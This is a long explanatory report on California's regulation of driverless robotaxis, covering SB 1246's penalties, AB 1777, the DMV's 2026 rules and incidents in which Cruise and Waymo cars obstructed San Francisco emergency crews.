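The Legislature left the DMV to decide how many minutes technicians have to arrive. An earlier proposal, described in a Senate Appropriations Committee analysis, would have required them to arrive within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time.

The guidelines could differ from the penalty's fixed limit. If the DMV decided that 45 minutes was reasonable in a remote area, a technician who arrived after 40 minutes would meet the guideline. The company could still face a penalty of up to $10,000 if its car had blocked an ambulance the whole time. The judge could consider the guideline when setting the amount.

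As of early December 2026, the DMV does not appear to have announced a workshop on the guidelines or released a draft. The law may not require it to start yet, because the section that orders the guidelines takes effect on the day they are due. The department's last set of autonomous vehicle regulations took 20 months from first draft to adoption. At that pace, it would have needed a draft by about November 2026 to finish on time, although guidelines on a single subject should take less work.

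### What cities can enforce and what they must leave to the DMV

The $5,000 penalty covers only section 38801, so cities must leave enforcement of most other duties to the DMV. That section's outage rule leaves a company's duties under section 38751 in place, but it doesn't let a city sue over them.

| Duty | Section | Can a city sue for up to $5,000? | Permit consequence written into the act |
|---|---|---|---|
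| Send a technician who can move the car | 38801 | Yes | None |
| Warn cities of a fleetwide failure | 38801 | Yes | None |
| Answer the emergency line; have enough remote staff and capacity | 38751 | No | No renewal, reinstatement or expansion without certified compliance |
| Acknowledge a geofencing message | 38751 | No | None |
| Use remote drivers who are in the US and properly licensed | 38754 | No | None |
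| Give remote staff control of vehicles without manual controls | 38803 | No | No deployment |
| Keep records and report every quarter | 38805 | No | None |

Companies certify their own emergency lines and remote staffing, but the requirement still gives the DMV some leverage over an operator that keeps expanding, because the DMV can't approve new areas or road types without the certificate. Operators of commercial trucks of 10,001 pounds or more don't need the certificate for those trucks, though they must still have the telephone line and enough remote staff. The DMV began allowing driverless trucks of this size in California in April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

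Where the act specifies no permit consequence, the DMV has to rely on its general powers. Since April 2026 these have included cutting a company's fleet, hours or operating area, or requiring a person in the car. On 11 November 2026 the department restricted Waymo's permit, barring the company from California's freeways. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and that another incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

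Losing access to freeways probably costs Waymo far more than a $5,000 penalty would. But the DMV imposed that restriction over what it called an imminent hazard, and it is much less likely to react as strongly to a late quarterly report or a remote driver with the wrong licence. A city that can't get through on the emergency line can complain to the DMV. If the same car then blocks an ambulance long enough to incur the $10,000 penalty, the city can also raise the unanswered calls in court as an aggravating circumstance.

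## San Francisco in 2023: blocked fire scenes and a regulator with one sanction

Many of SB 1246's duties respond to problems that San Francisco's firefighters began to report in writing in April 2022. Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, were then running cars in the city with nobody inside. In one of the first reports, an engine was heading to a fire just after four in the morning when it came up behind a rubbish truck stopped in its lane. A Cruise car coming the other way stopped alongside the truck and blocked the street. The engine could not get through until the rubbish collector ran back and moved the truck.

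That year, state regulators let Cruise charge for driverless rides on roughly 30% of the city's streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and let Waymo test without a safety driver, according to Planetizen's *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car ‘Mayhem’ in Letter to State* (2023). Both companies then asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for permission to do more.

### The January 2023 letters

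In late January 2023, San Francisco's transport officials wrote to the CPUC to protest both applications. They had received reports of 92 incidents involving Cruise cars in the second half of 2022 (Fortune, 2023). In the letter about Waymo, the county transportation authority said the unplanned stops it knew of were probably a fraction of the total. Most reports came in late at night, when few people would notice a stalled car, and many witnesses would not think to call 911 about one.

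The reported stops clustered downtown, on bus and tram routes and on the city's "High Injury Network", the 12% of streets where more than 68% of severe and fatal crashes occur, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. Some of that clustering may only reflect where people were awake to see the cars. The officials wanted companies to report more incidents and show that their cars could handle rush hour before expanding.

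Few of these incidents involved firefighters, but those that did were alarming. In June 2022, a driverless car stopped in front of hoses supplying water to a burning building, then sped up to 10 or 15 miles an hour and drove over them. On 22 January 2023, a Cruise car kept rolling towards a crew and its hoses on Hayes Street until a firefighter smashed the car's window.

### What the firefighters recorded

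According to a sworn declaration by Darius Luttropp, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, firefighters had to file a report whenever a driverless car changed what they would normally have done, or when they thought it was dangerous. They first used a general "Unusual Occurrence" form, but there were so many cases that the department gave them a dedicated one in June 2023. The declaration accompanies *San Francisco’s Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded* (Tumlin, Chang and Hillis, 2023).

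The totals vary with the dates they cover. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) told the CPUC of about 50 reports for 2023 up to early August. Mission Local (2023) counted 55 as of 8 August, and Luttropp had read nearly 60 from April 2022 to 11 August 2023. The firefighters' union has since cited more than 70 cases of interference at fire or medical scenes, which would fit a count that continued past August. The much larger figure of almost 600 covers every kind of driverless incident reported to the city, including blocked buses and ordinary traffic jams.

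The reports give only the crews' side, and some describe a scare more than a delay. Luttropp still believed the reports undercounted the problem, because crews often had more urgent work after a fire than filling in a form.

On 24 January, a Cruise car drove up to a crew putting out a pavement fire and stopped on their hose, between them and their engine. The firefighters could not move it. They reached an operator through the car's intercom after several minutes, and it took another five minutes to get the car off the hose. One of the officers who reviewed the report wrote that the incident should be grounds for stopping the whole programme.

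A windstorm on 21 March led to four reports, the most for any day. Two Cruise cars drove through caution tape on Clay Street, snagged a fallen overhead trolley wire on their roofs and dragged it uphill. Transit staff had already cut power to the wire. Two Cruise employees came to take manual control and had to back the cars half a block downhill to release the tension.

Waymo cars also blocked fire engines at their stations. On 9 May, one stopped behind a fire truck that was reversing into its station on Webster Street. A firefighter leaned in at the window to talk to Waymo's attendant, who could not move the car and said the firefighter couldn't either. The window rolled up while they were talking. The crew eventually drove around the block so that the car could leave. On 7 June, a driverless car trapped Engine 2 inside its station for more than eight minutes while a remote Waymo employee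 tried to switch the car to manual mode.

Robotaxis also delayed responses to medical calls. Luttropp described crews backing out of streets that Cruise or Waymo cars had blocked and taking another route to a medical or fire call, which added several minutes. When a car blocks a fire vehicle, dispatchers commonly send a replacement, which almost always has farther to travel. In June, a Cruise car also arrived at the scene of a shooting in the Mission District. In a video described by SFist (2023), someone insists that the car must leave immediately, but it does not appear to move.

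### What the companies disputed

Three days before the CPUC voted on the two applications, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commissioners that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles". The same day, Prashanthi Rao Raman, a Cruise vice president, rejected the term "unexpected stop". According to the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Raman said that Cruise's cars were designed to stop whenever that was the safest thing to do. Cruise instead counted "vehicle retrieval events", in which a car got stuck and staff had to fetch it.

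Cruise recorded 177 retrievals between 1 January and 18 July 2023, 26 of them with a passenger aboard. That was about one every 11,500 miles, and Raman said the rate had improved to one every 30,000 miles by June. Roughly 17% happened because a remote assistant had told the car to stop too soon. Cruise said retrievals took an average of 14 minutes to resolve, but Tumlin and colleagues objected that it had not explained whether it started counting when the car stopped or only once the company had decided to send somebody.

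Cruise and the fire department count different things, so their figures do not contradict each other. If a car blocks an engine for a minute and then drives off, the fire department reports it, but Cruise has no retrieval to count. Firefighters don't hear about a car that breaks down on an empty street at 3 a.m. and has to be retrieved. Nobody could match the two lists without the companies' logs.

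Raman also said that Cruise's cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions, and that no passenger had been harmed during a retrieval. That is a serious point in Cruise's favour, but it doesn't show how often the cars delayed fire engines. Waymo stressed that it had trained more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters. The city replied that the training did not address the problems crews were having.

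### Round-the-clock fares, then half a fleet

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on fleet size. Cruise had argued that the vote concerned only fares, since the DMV had already allowed it to expand. The city thought fares would give the companies a reason to put far more cars on the road. In July, when Cruise had 390 cars in all, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had told investors that San Francisco could absorb several thousand.

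The CPUC acknowledged that Cruise's cars had interfered with first responders, but it did not require the company to improve as a condition of approval. San Francisco asked the CPUC on 16 August to suspend the Cruise and Waymo approvals, and in September to reconsider them. The city's lawyers argued that the CPUC shared responsibility for public safety with the DMV and could have set stricter limits than the DMV had.

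The day after the approval vote, ten Cruise cars stalled on three streets in North Beach. Cruise blamed a shortage of mobile bandwidth caused by a music festival more than four miles away.

Late on 17 August, a fire engine on its way to an emergency collided with a Cruise car at a junction. Cruise said the car had entered on a green light, and an ambulance took away its only passenger with injuries that the company believed were not severe (Fortune, 2023). Cruise also pointed out that the engine was not in its own lane, according to *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s* (Hetzner, 2023). The engine's position may have made its movements hard for the car to predict, but drivers must give way to an engine with its lights and siren on, even at a green light.

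Within two days Cruise had halved its active fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the DMV investigated. Hull (2023) reported that the state ordered the cut. The Assembly committee's later account describes a voluntary reduction that the DMV worked out with Cruise, and SFCTA's *San Francisco’s Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023) also describes an agreement. An agreement is the more convincing explanation because the DMV could not order a company to run fewer cars until its April 2026 rules.

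### Suspend, revoke or do nothing

The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had no formal response proportionate to a single blocked fire engine. Even a short suspension would have stopped every car the permit covered. By June 2026, the department had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, the latter after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021.

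A person who fails to give way to an emergency vehicle pays $490 and gets a point on their licence, but San Francisco concluded that it could not issue tickets for moving violations to driverless cars. In California, such a ticket is legally a kind of arrest, which ends when the driver signs a promise to appear in court, and software cannot sign anything.

An officer can, however, leave a parking ticket on a car with no driver. The Vehicle Code forbids stopping within 15 feet of a fire station driveway, so the city could arguably have ticketed a robotaxi that stalled there. But the fine would have meant little to a subsidiary of General Motors, and a parking ticket would not have covered a car that drove over a hose.

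Informal pressure partly made up for the lack of other sanctions. Cruise probably accepted the cut to its fleet because the DMV could otherwise have suspended its permit. The city also began sending the companies the locations of active fires and how far to stay from them, and both companies said they had improved their software. In October 2023, San Francisco officials said it was too early to tell whether any of this had worked.

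### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise's service ended after a crash that did not involve a fire engine. On 2 October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. The committee's paper calls this both a revocation and a suspension. The DMV used its one sanction over a serious injury and questions about the company's honesty, after more than a year of fire department reports had led to no formal penalty.

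General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise, and in February 2025 Cruise confirmed that its robotaxi service would not return. General Motors still uses the technology in Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system for private cars.

### The 2023 incidents under the 2028 penalty

None of the fire department incidents described here clearly lasted more than 30 minutes after a request for a technician, the threshold for the $10,000 penalty.

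| Date in 2023 | Incident | Recorded delay | Would the $10,000 penalty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Cruise car stops on a fire hose | Several minutes, then five more | No |
| 7 June | Driverless car shuts Engine 2 in its station | More than 8 minutes | No |
| 14 July | Cruise car takes up the space for a ladder truck at an occupied, burning block of flats | At least 30 seconds | Not on the recorded time |
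| 26 July | Cruise car stops beside an engine at a fire | About 30 minutes | Probably not |
| 17 August | Cruise car and fire engine collide | Not recorded | No sign of a long obstruction |

The 26 July case comes closest to qualifying for the penalty. A firefighter estimated that the car stayed for "approximately 30 minutes", and remote staff eventually directed it away. If the crew had asked for a technician five minutes after the car arrived, only about 25 of those minutes would have counted. The penalty would apply only if the estimate was too low or the request came almost as soon as the car arrived, and the published accounts don't mention a request.

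Longer cases may exist. City records show driverless cars stopping for anywhere from minutes to hours, but that range includes stops of every kind and doesn't show that the longest ones delayed an emergency crew. Firefighters had to report an incident's time, place and effect on their work. They had no particular reason to record when they asked the company to send someone, which is the time a city attorney will need.

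Many of the worst reports concern moving cars, which can burst a hose in a second. Luttropp said a fire in San Francisco can double in size in a minute, and the city told the CPUC that companies should clear their cars immediately. If Cruise's average of 14 minutes was accurate, its typical retrieval was far too slow for the fire department but well within the new limit.

The $5,000 penalty for failing to send a technician immediately could have applied more often, although the reports rarely show when a company sent anyone. On 28 July a firefighter put a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Cruise car that had come dangerously close to a fire truck. Cruise's representative asked the crew to remove the cone so that remote staff could move the car, but the firefighter refused until "a live person" was there to move it. Under SB 1246, a crew in that position could insist on a technician. If the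 technician then took 40 minutes, Cruise could ask the judge to reduce the penalty because its remote staff had offered to move the car much sooner.

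## AB 1777 and the DMV regulations of 2026: duties and notices without fines

In January 2023, a San Francisco fire crew with a Cruise car parked on its hose needed several minutes to reach anyone at the company. Assembly Bill 1777, which Newsom signed on 27 September 2024, was California's first attempt to ensure that robotaxi companies answer first responders' calls. Its emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 and cover vehicles operating without a human operator on board.

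### Reaching someone who can move the car

*Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) requires a company to run an emergency telephone line, free to public agencies, whenever one of its driverless vehicles is on a public road. A remote operator with "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles on the road must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a remote operator within 30 seconds.

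The operator must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or cause it to move as an official directs. Because the list uses "or", an operator could argue that one of these abilities is enough, as it could under SB 1246's rule on vehicles without a steering wheel.

The words "cause to move" probably help Waymo, because a remote assistant can cause a car to move by giving its software a new goal, without steering it. The May 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) called for an operator who could "move" the car, which sounds like remote driving.

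If a car has an override system that lets someone at the scene move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the system in an emergency and train them to use it. But the act does not require companies to install an override, so this duty does little to help a crew facing a vehicle with no manual controls.

Both 30-second limits apply to answering. The act sets no deadline for getting the car out of the way.

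The DMV wrote these duties into its own rules, with some differences. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets "remote operations support personnel" take the call, and California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* includes customer support staff and dispatchers in that group. Article 3.8 lists the power to stop or move the car separately, so the person who answers might have to find a colleague who can do it. The act gives that power to the operator who answers, and a regulation cannot relax a statute, so a company that relied on the looser wording would be taking a risk.

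The only sanction AB 1777 itself provides for neglecting these duties is that a company without a compliance certificate can't renew, reinstate or expand its permit. SB 1246 keeps this condition. Renewal hardly matters for a commercial service, because a deployment permit has no expiry date. Expansion matters more, but a company doesn't have to apply to the DMV just to add cars, so Waymo could put thousands more on the streets it already serves without a new certificate.

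### Two minutes to give the order

An official who sends an emergency geofencing message to clear an area can identify the area by street address, intersection or coordinates, and must state how long the restriction will last. The company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes of receiving the message.

The two-minute deadline is for the company to send the order, not for the cars to leave. Under the act, a company that sends the order after 90 seconds has met the deadline even if a car takes another ten minutes to get through traffic, or has broken down and stays where it is. The California DMV made this easy to misread in its April press release, where it described companies directing their fleets "to leave the identified areas within two minutes" and wrote that any car already inside the zone "must exit".

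The regulation also sets no deadline for vehicles to leave. Article 3.8 repeats the duty to issue a direction within two minutes, and the definition of an "avoidance area" in Article 3.7 also refers only to issuing a direction. Article 3.8 adds that the avoidance area must stay in place for as long as the official specifies, including any extension, so a company can't let its cars return before that period ends.

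The DMV's warning in the release still has some legal basis. The department can restrict a permit when a company's operations pose an unreasonable risk of injury, whether or not the company met a particular deadline. If robotaxis repeatedly stayed among fire crews after a message, the department could act on that ground, but it would have to show the risk and could not rely on a two-minute exit rule alone.

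An agency that wants to send these messages must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the information needed to send them. A fire department that waits until a wildfire starts could therefore be unable to send messages to one of the companies. San Francisco was already sending companies the locations of active fires in 2023, but it depended on their cooperation.

### Why a notice is not a ticket

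Before the act took effect, KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reported that police would soon be able to ticket driverless cars. Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, also wrote that the law lets police "cite" them. The DMV used "cite" in its own press release, so it is partly responsible for the confusion.

An officer can write a notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine, unlike the ticket a human driver would get. The notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened.

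The May 2024 draft of AB 1777 would have had officers cite the manufacturer for a violation by a car driving itself. If a technical or software error caused the violation, the manufacturer would have had 60 days after a conviction or judgment to fix the error. The enacted version contains neither provision.

A notice can still matter, depending on what the DMV does with it. Only a peace officer can issue one, for a breach of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance. The officer must observe the alleged violation, and the autonomous technology must have been engaged at the time. A fire captain who finds a robotaxi blocking the station doors would therefore normally need a police officer to come and see it.

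The notice then takes one of two routes:

| | To the company | To the DMV |
|---|---|---|
| After a traffic stop | The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or may hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene | The company forwards it within 72 hours of receipt |
| Without a traffic stop | The officer sends it to the company's listed address within 72 hours of the incident | The officer sends a copy within 72 hours of the incident, and the company also forwards it within 72 hours of receipt |

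An officer who thinks the car's driving created a danger or a risk of injury can mark the notice for priority review. That cuts the company's deadline from 72 hours to 24.

One weakness of the process after a traffic stop is that the DMV relies on the company to report its own car, because the officer does not send the DMV a copy of the notice. The deadline runs from "receipt", but the rules do not specify whether a company receives a notice when the officer puts it in the car or when an employee finds it there. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, suggests a partial answer by stating that the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming. A company told this would struggle to argue that it knew nothing until an employee found the notice a week later. If a company files late, the DMV can restrict,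 suspend or revoke its permit.

Once the notice arrives, the department reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company has to fix, if anything, according to a DMV spokesperson in the Miami Herald. The DMV can ask for sensor data, the car's braking and steering commands, and audio and video of the traffic stop. A company that ignores such a request risks its permit. These records could give the DMV a much better account of an incident than an officer's ticket would. If the cause is a software fault, the company could correct it across the whole fleet.

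The DMV does not appear to have published a count of notices since July 2026, so it is not known how often police have used the new power. The DMV should have the figures, because companies must forward every notice they receive.

### Sanctions short of suspension

In 2023, the DMV could suspend Cruise's permit, revoke it or try to negotiate. An earlier version of AB 1777 would have let the department impose smaller sanctions, but the final version did not include them, so the department created them by regulation instead. It took public comments in three rounds between April 2025 and February 2026 and announced on 28 April 2026 that it had adopted the rules.

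When a problem does not call for a full suspension or revocation, the DMV can now:

- cut the number of cars a company runs each day in a particular area
- restrict where, on which roads or in what weather they run
- shorten their operating hours
- require a test driver or support worker in the car

The list is open-ended. If a company's cars repeatedly blocked fire engines, for instance, the DMV could bar the cars from streets around certain fire stations or require an employee on board in one district. It cannot fine the company under AB 1777 or Article 3.8.

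A restriction normally takes effect after 30 days' written notice. A company that wants a hearing before that date must request it within ten days. If it does and the department hasn't decided by the effective date, the department must postpone the restriction.

The DMV can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that somebody will suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury will get worse, before the department can finish investigating. A single stalled car would rarely meet that test, but repeated delays to ambulances might, because the definition covers existing injuries that get worse. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. Whether or not there is an imminent hazard, the DMV's director or an employee appointed by the director makes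 the decision, so the company's first appeal is to the department that sanctioned it.

To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data on how it has fixed the problem. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

The only permit sanction reported since July is a restriction that has kept Waymo off California's freeways since 11 November. The DMV based it on an imminent hazard, which is the test for restricting a permit immediately, and applied it to the company's deployment and driverless testing permits. Waymo could keep operating on surface streets.

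According to KQED, both the construction-closure incident on Highway 101 and the Highway Patrol incident on Highway 280 happened in the week of the order, so the department took a few days at most to respond, although it did not announce the restriction until 17 November. On Highway 280, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them.

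Waymo had had similar problems before. After its cars entered construction zones on 18 May, the company stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. It resumed them in late July with updated software, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions", but it is unclear whether the DMV had imposed those restrictions or meant Waymo's own pause.

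Before freeway rides can resume, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company emphasized that no one was hurt and there were no collisions in the Highway 101 construction closure, and said it was working with the DMV to return to freeways. It is unclear whether the restriction was still in force in early December.

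SB 1246's $10,000 penalty would probably not have applied to either incident, even if the law had been in force. A car that tries to get past a traffic break endangers officers for seconds or minutes, and there is no sign that anyone requested a technician and then waited half an hour. For this kind of dangerous driving, the DMV's power over permits is far more useful than the new penalty.

But the ban does not show how the DMV would treat a company whose cars merely get stuck. Construction workers on a freeway face an obvious risk of severe injury. When a robotaxi delays a fire engine, the harm depends on the emergency the engine is heading to, and the DMV may not learn of that harm for weeks.

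### Reports on stuck cars

The reports the DMV now requires on immobilized cars should help it spot such problems. Every company with a level 4 or 5 vehicle in deployment must file one each quarter, even if it has nothing to report. The first should cover July to September 2026, the first full quarter after the rules took effect. For commercial fleets, the data include the date, time and coordinates of each immobilization and the car's vehicle identification number, so the department could compare an entry with a fire crew's account of the same incident.

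An applicant for a new deployment permit must also submit its immobilization record for the previous 12 months. The DMV can therefore consider how often a company's test cars get stuck when it decides whether to let them carry paying passengers.

The reports leave out cars that drive off on a remote assistant's advice, no matter how much trouble they caused first. Article 3.8 also does not require the DMV to publish the reports, and cities have no guaranteed access to them.

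### Heavy trucks

The April rules also ended California's ban on driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. In 2023, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept heavy driverless trucks off the state's roads, and the DMV then began writing rules to allow them, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters. Public bodies and universities can also run driverless transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds.

A self-driving truck company must log 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can deploy commercially. Up to 400,000 miles in each phase can come from other states. The trucks must keep to specified routes and stay off local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and charging stations. These restrictions should keep most of the trucks off residential streets.

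AB 1777 requires less of these trucks than of robotaxis. Their operators must run the emergency telephone line and pass on geofencing messages, but the act exempts the trucks from the rules on voice devices and override access. A firefighter beside a stalled truck may therefore have to find the right telephone number first, and a loaded truck is too heavy to push aside by hand. The act lets the DMV write separate emergency rules for trucks. Article 3.8 already requires remote staff to follow first responders' directions when a truck needs a detour, but this does not help if the truck cannot move.

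### A blocked station under the rules now in force

Suppose a robotaxi stops across the doors of a fire station in December 2026. The captain uses the car's voice device, and a remote assistant answers after 20 seconds but cannot get the car to move. If the car has a working override, the crew can push it out of the way. Otherwise, neither AB 1777 nor Article 3.8 requires the company to send anyone, although the notice procedure allows for a company representative "arriving at the scene".

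The car could stay there for an hour and a half without the company missing a deadline. A police officer could write a notice of noncompliance, which the company would forward to the DMV within three days. Under AB 1777, the city attorney could not sue over the delay, and no court could order a civil penalty.

Cortese wrote SB 1246 to fill these gaps by adding a duty to send a technician, monetary penalties and a right for city and county lawyers to sue. The companies wanted the Legislature to wait and see how the 2024 act and the DMV's rules worked. That was reasonable for software faults and dangerous driving, since the DMV can now demand data and restrict a fleet within days. But waiting would not have created a duty to send someone to the fire station, because neither the act nor the rules contain one.

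## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 and the Redwood City grass fire

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of Pacific Gas and Electric's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stop at them. Fortune (2025) reported that some sat in the middle of junctions with their hazard lights blinking while other drivers swerved around them. SEIU California, SB 1246's sponsor, made the power cut central to its case for the bill.

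### Why the cars stopped

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) said that the reply usually comes promptly. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the power cut, Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

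At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual level, and cars began to wait at junctions for answers. Waymo has not disclosed how many assistants were on duty. Six months later, legislators heard a figure of about 70 for the whole country. If that many were on duty and only a quarter of the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area that day had asked for help at once, each assistant would have had about three requests to handle, on top of any from other cities.

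According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as a separate problem.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. By the end of January it had added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, and an internal alert triggered by a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

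### From the first dark signals to the mayor's texts

The city's account comes mainly from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a joint filing by the agency and the fire, police and emergency management departments. *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), which Mass Transit reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle, adds the text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive.

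| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights are already dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; dispatchers start calling its emergency line |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests overwhelm Waymo's remote staff |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma Street; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
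| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move that car |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana about the same fire |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its rides; city staff ask when a field team will reach the car blocking the ambulance |
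| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the locations are clear |

Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The city's records show that at least one car was in a fire crew's way by mid-afternoon, and that dispatchers were calling two hours before the surge in requests. The car at the substation may have stopped for a reason other than the dark signals, but Waymo had signs of trouble well before 5 p.m.

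Lurie sent five texts in three hours, listing blocked locations from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset. Mawakana answered the first ones with a thumbs-up emoji, and the two also spoke by phone. Lurie later said he had asked Waymo to get its cars off the road immediately. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that Waymo's teams had cleared the locations before 7 p.m. and apologized that nobody had told him.

After rides were suspended, empty robotaxis still had to park or return to a depot through the same traffic, so the city received more reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m. than at any other time that day.

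### 1,593 stops by at most 829 cars

Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. People have often misreported this figure, the best known from the power cut, as the number of cars that stopped. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once.

Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook* changed the figure to "approximately 1,500 Waymo vehicles". The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that nearly 1,600 Waymos froze. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that "thousands" of robotaxis stalled, which is more than Waymo had in the city. Nobody outside the company knows how many different cars stopped, but it cannot be more than 829.

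The 1,593 stops include more than failures at dark signals, because the CPUC counts any stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received, and that the total may include cars held up by ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Staff had to fetch the car in the remaining cases. There were at least 63 of these, according to SFCTA's account of a 2 March 2026 hearing by a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors. Some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two that first responders had moved, while the city reported at least four in its filing. The city's number is more believable because firefighters can push a car aside without telling Waymo.

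San Francisco's own count is much smaller. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The count leaves out general complaints that gave no location, and city staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles in seven of the incidents, once for 41 minutes.

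The city most needs to know how long each stop lasted. Waymo reports these durations to the CPUC but treats them as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) described how little the company would say at a CPUC conference on 9 January. Waymo released the totals three weeks later. At the March hearing it apologized for the disruption but still declined to give the durations. In a lawsuit under SB 1246, a city attorney could ask the court to make the company produce them.

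### The crews that Waymo's cars held up

The fire department's dispatch records identify three emergency responses that Waymo cars disrupted. SEIU wrote of blocked "fire trucks and ambulances", but the records list only one blocked ambulance. There may have been others, since the city doesn't design these records to track robotaxis.

At the substation, firefighters had to move the Waymo car to make room for other units. The records show no request for a technician, so none of the delay would count toward SB 1246's 30 minutes, and the $10,000 penalty would not apply.

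The ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, is a much stronger case. City staff asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m., so under the 2028 rule the company would have had until 5:58. At 5:55 city staff were still asking when the field team would arrive. The ambulance had set out at 5:14. If the car held it for the full 40 minutes, the penalty would apply as long as the ambulance reached the car after 5:18. That is quite likely, but the records don't give the time. A detour could also have caused part of the delay, so the car might have blocked the ambulance for less than 40 minutes.

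Waymo could also object that city staff, according to the filing, asked for "relocation of the AV" rather than a technician, and that a remote assistant can sometimes relocate a car. The city would point to the second call, which suggests that both sides expected a field team. A judge would probably accept that as a request for a technician, though perhaps only from when someone first mentioned the team. Dispatchers could avoid the problem by using the statute's words.

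On Grant Avenue, the first fire engine arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit on its way to the fire. If the 5:43 p.m. call counted as a request, the 30 minutes would have ended at 6:13. The car was still there at 5:53, and Mawakana's message suggests that it had gone by 7 p.m., so it may have blocked the street for anywhere from ten minutes to more than an hour.

If both the ambulance and the Grant Avenue unit waited long enough, the two penalties would have totaled at most $20,000, or $10,000 each. Each failure to send a technician immediately could have added as much as $5,000, and so could Waymo's failure to notify the city of a fleetwide problem.

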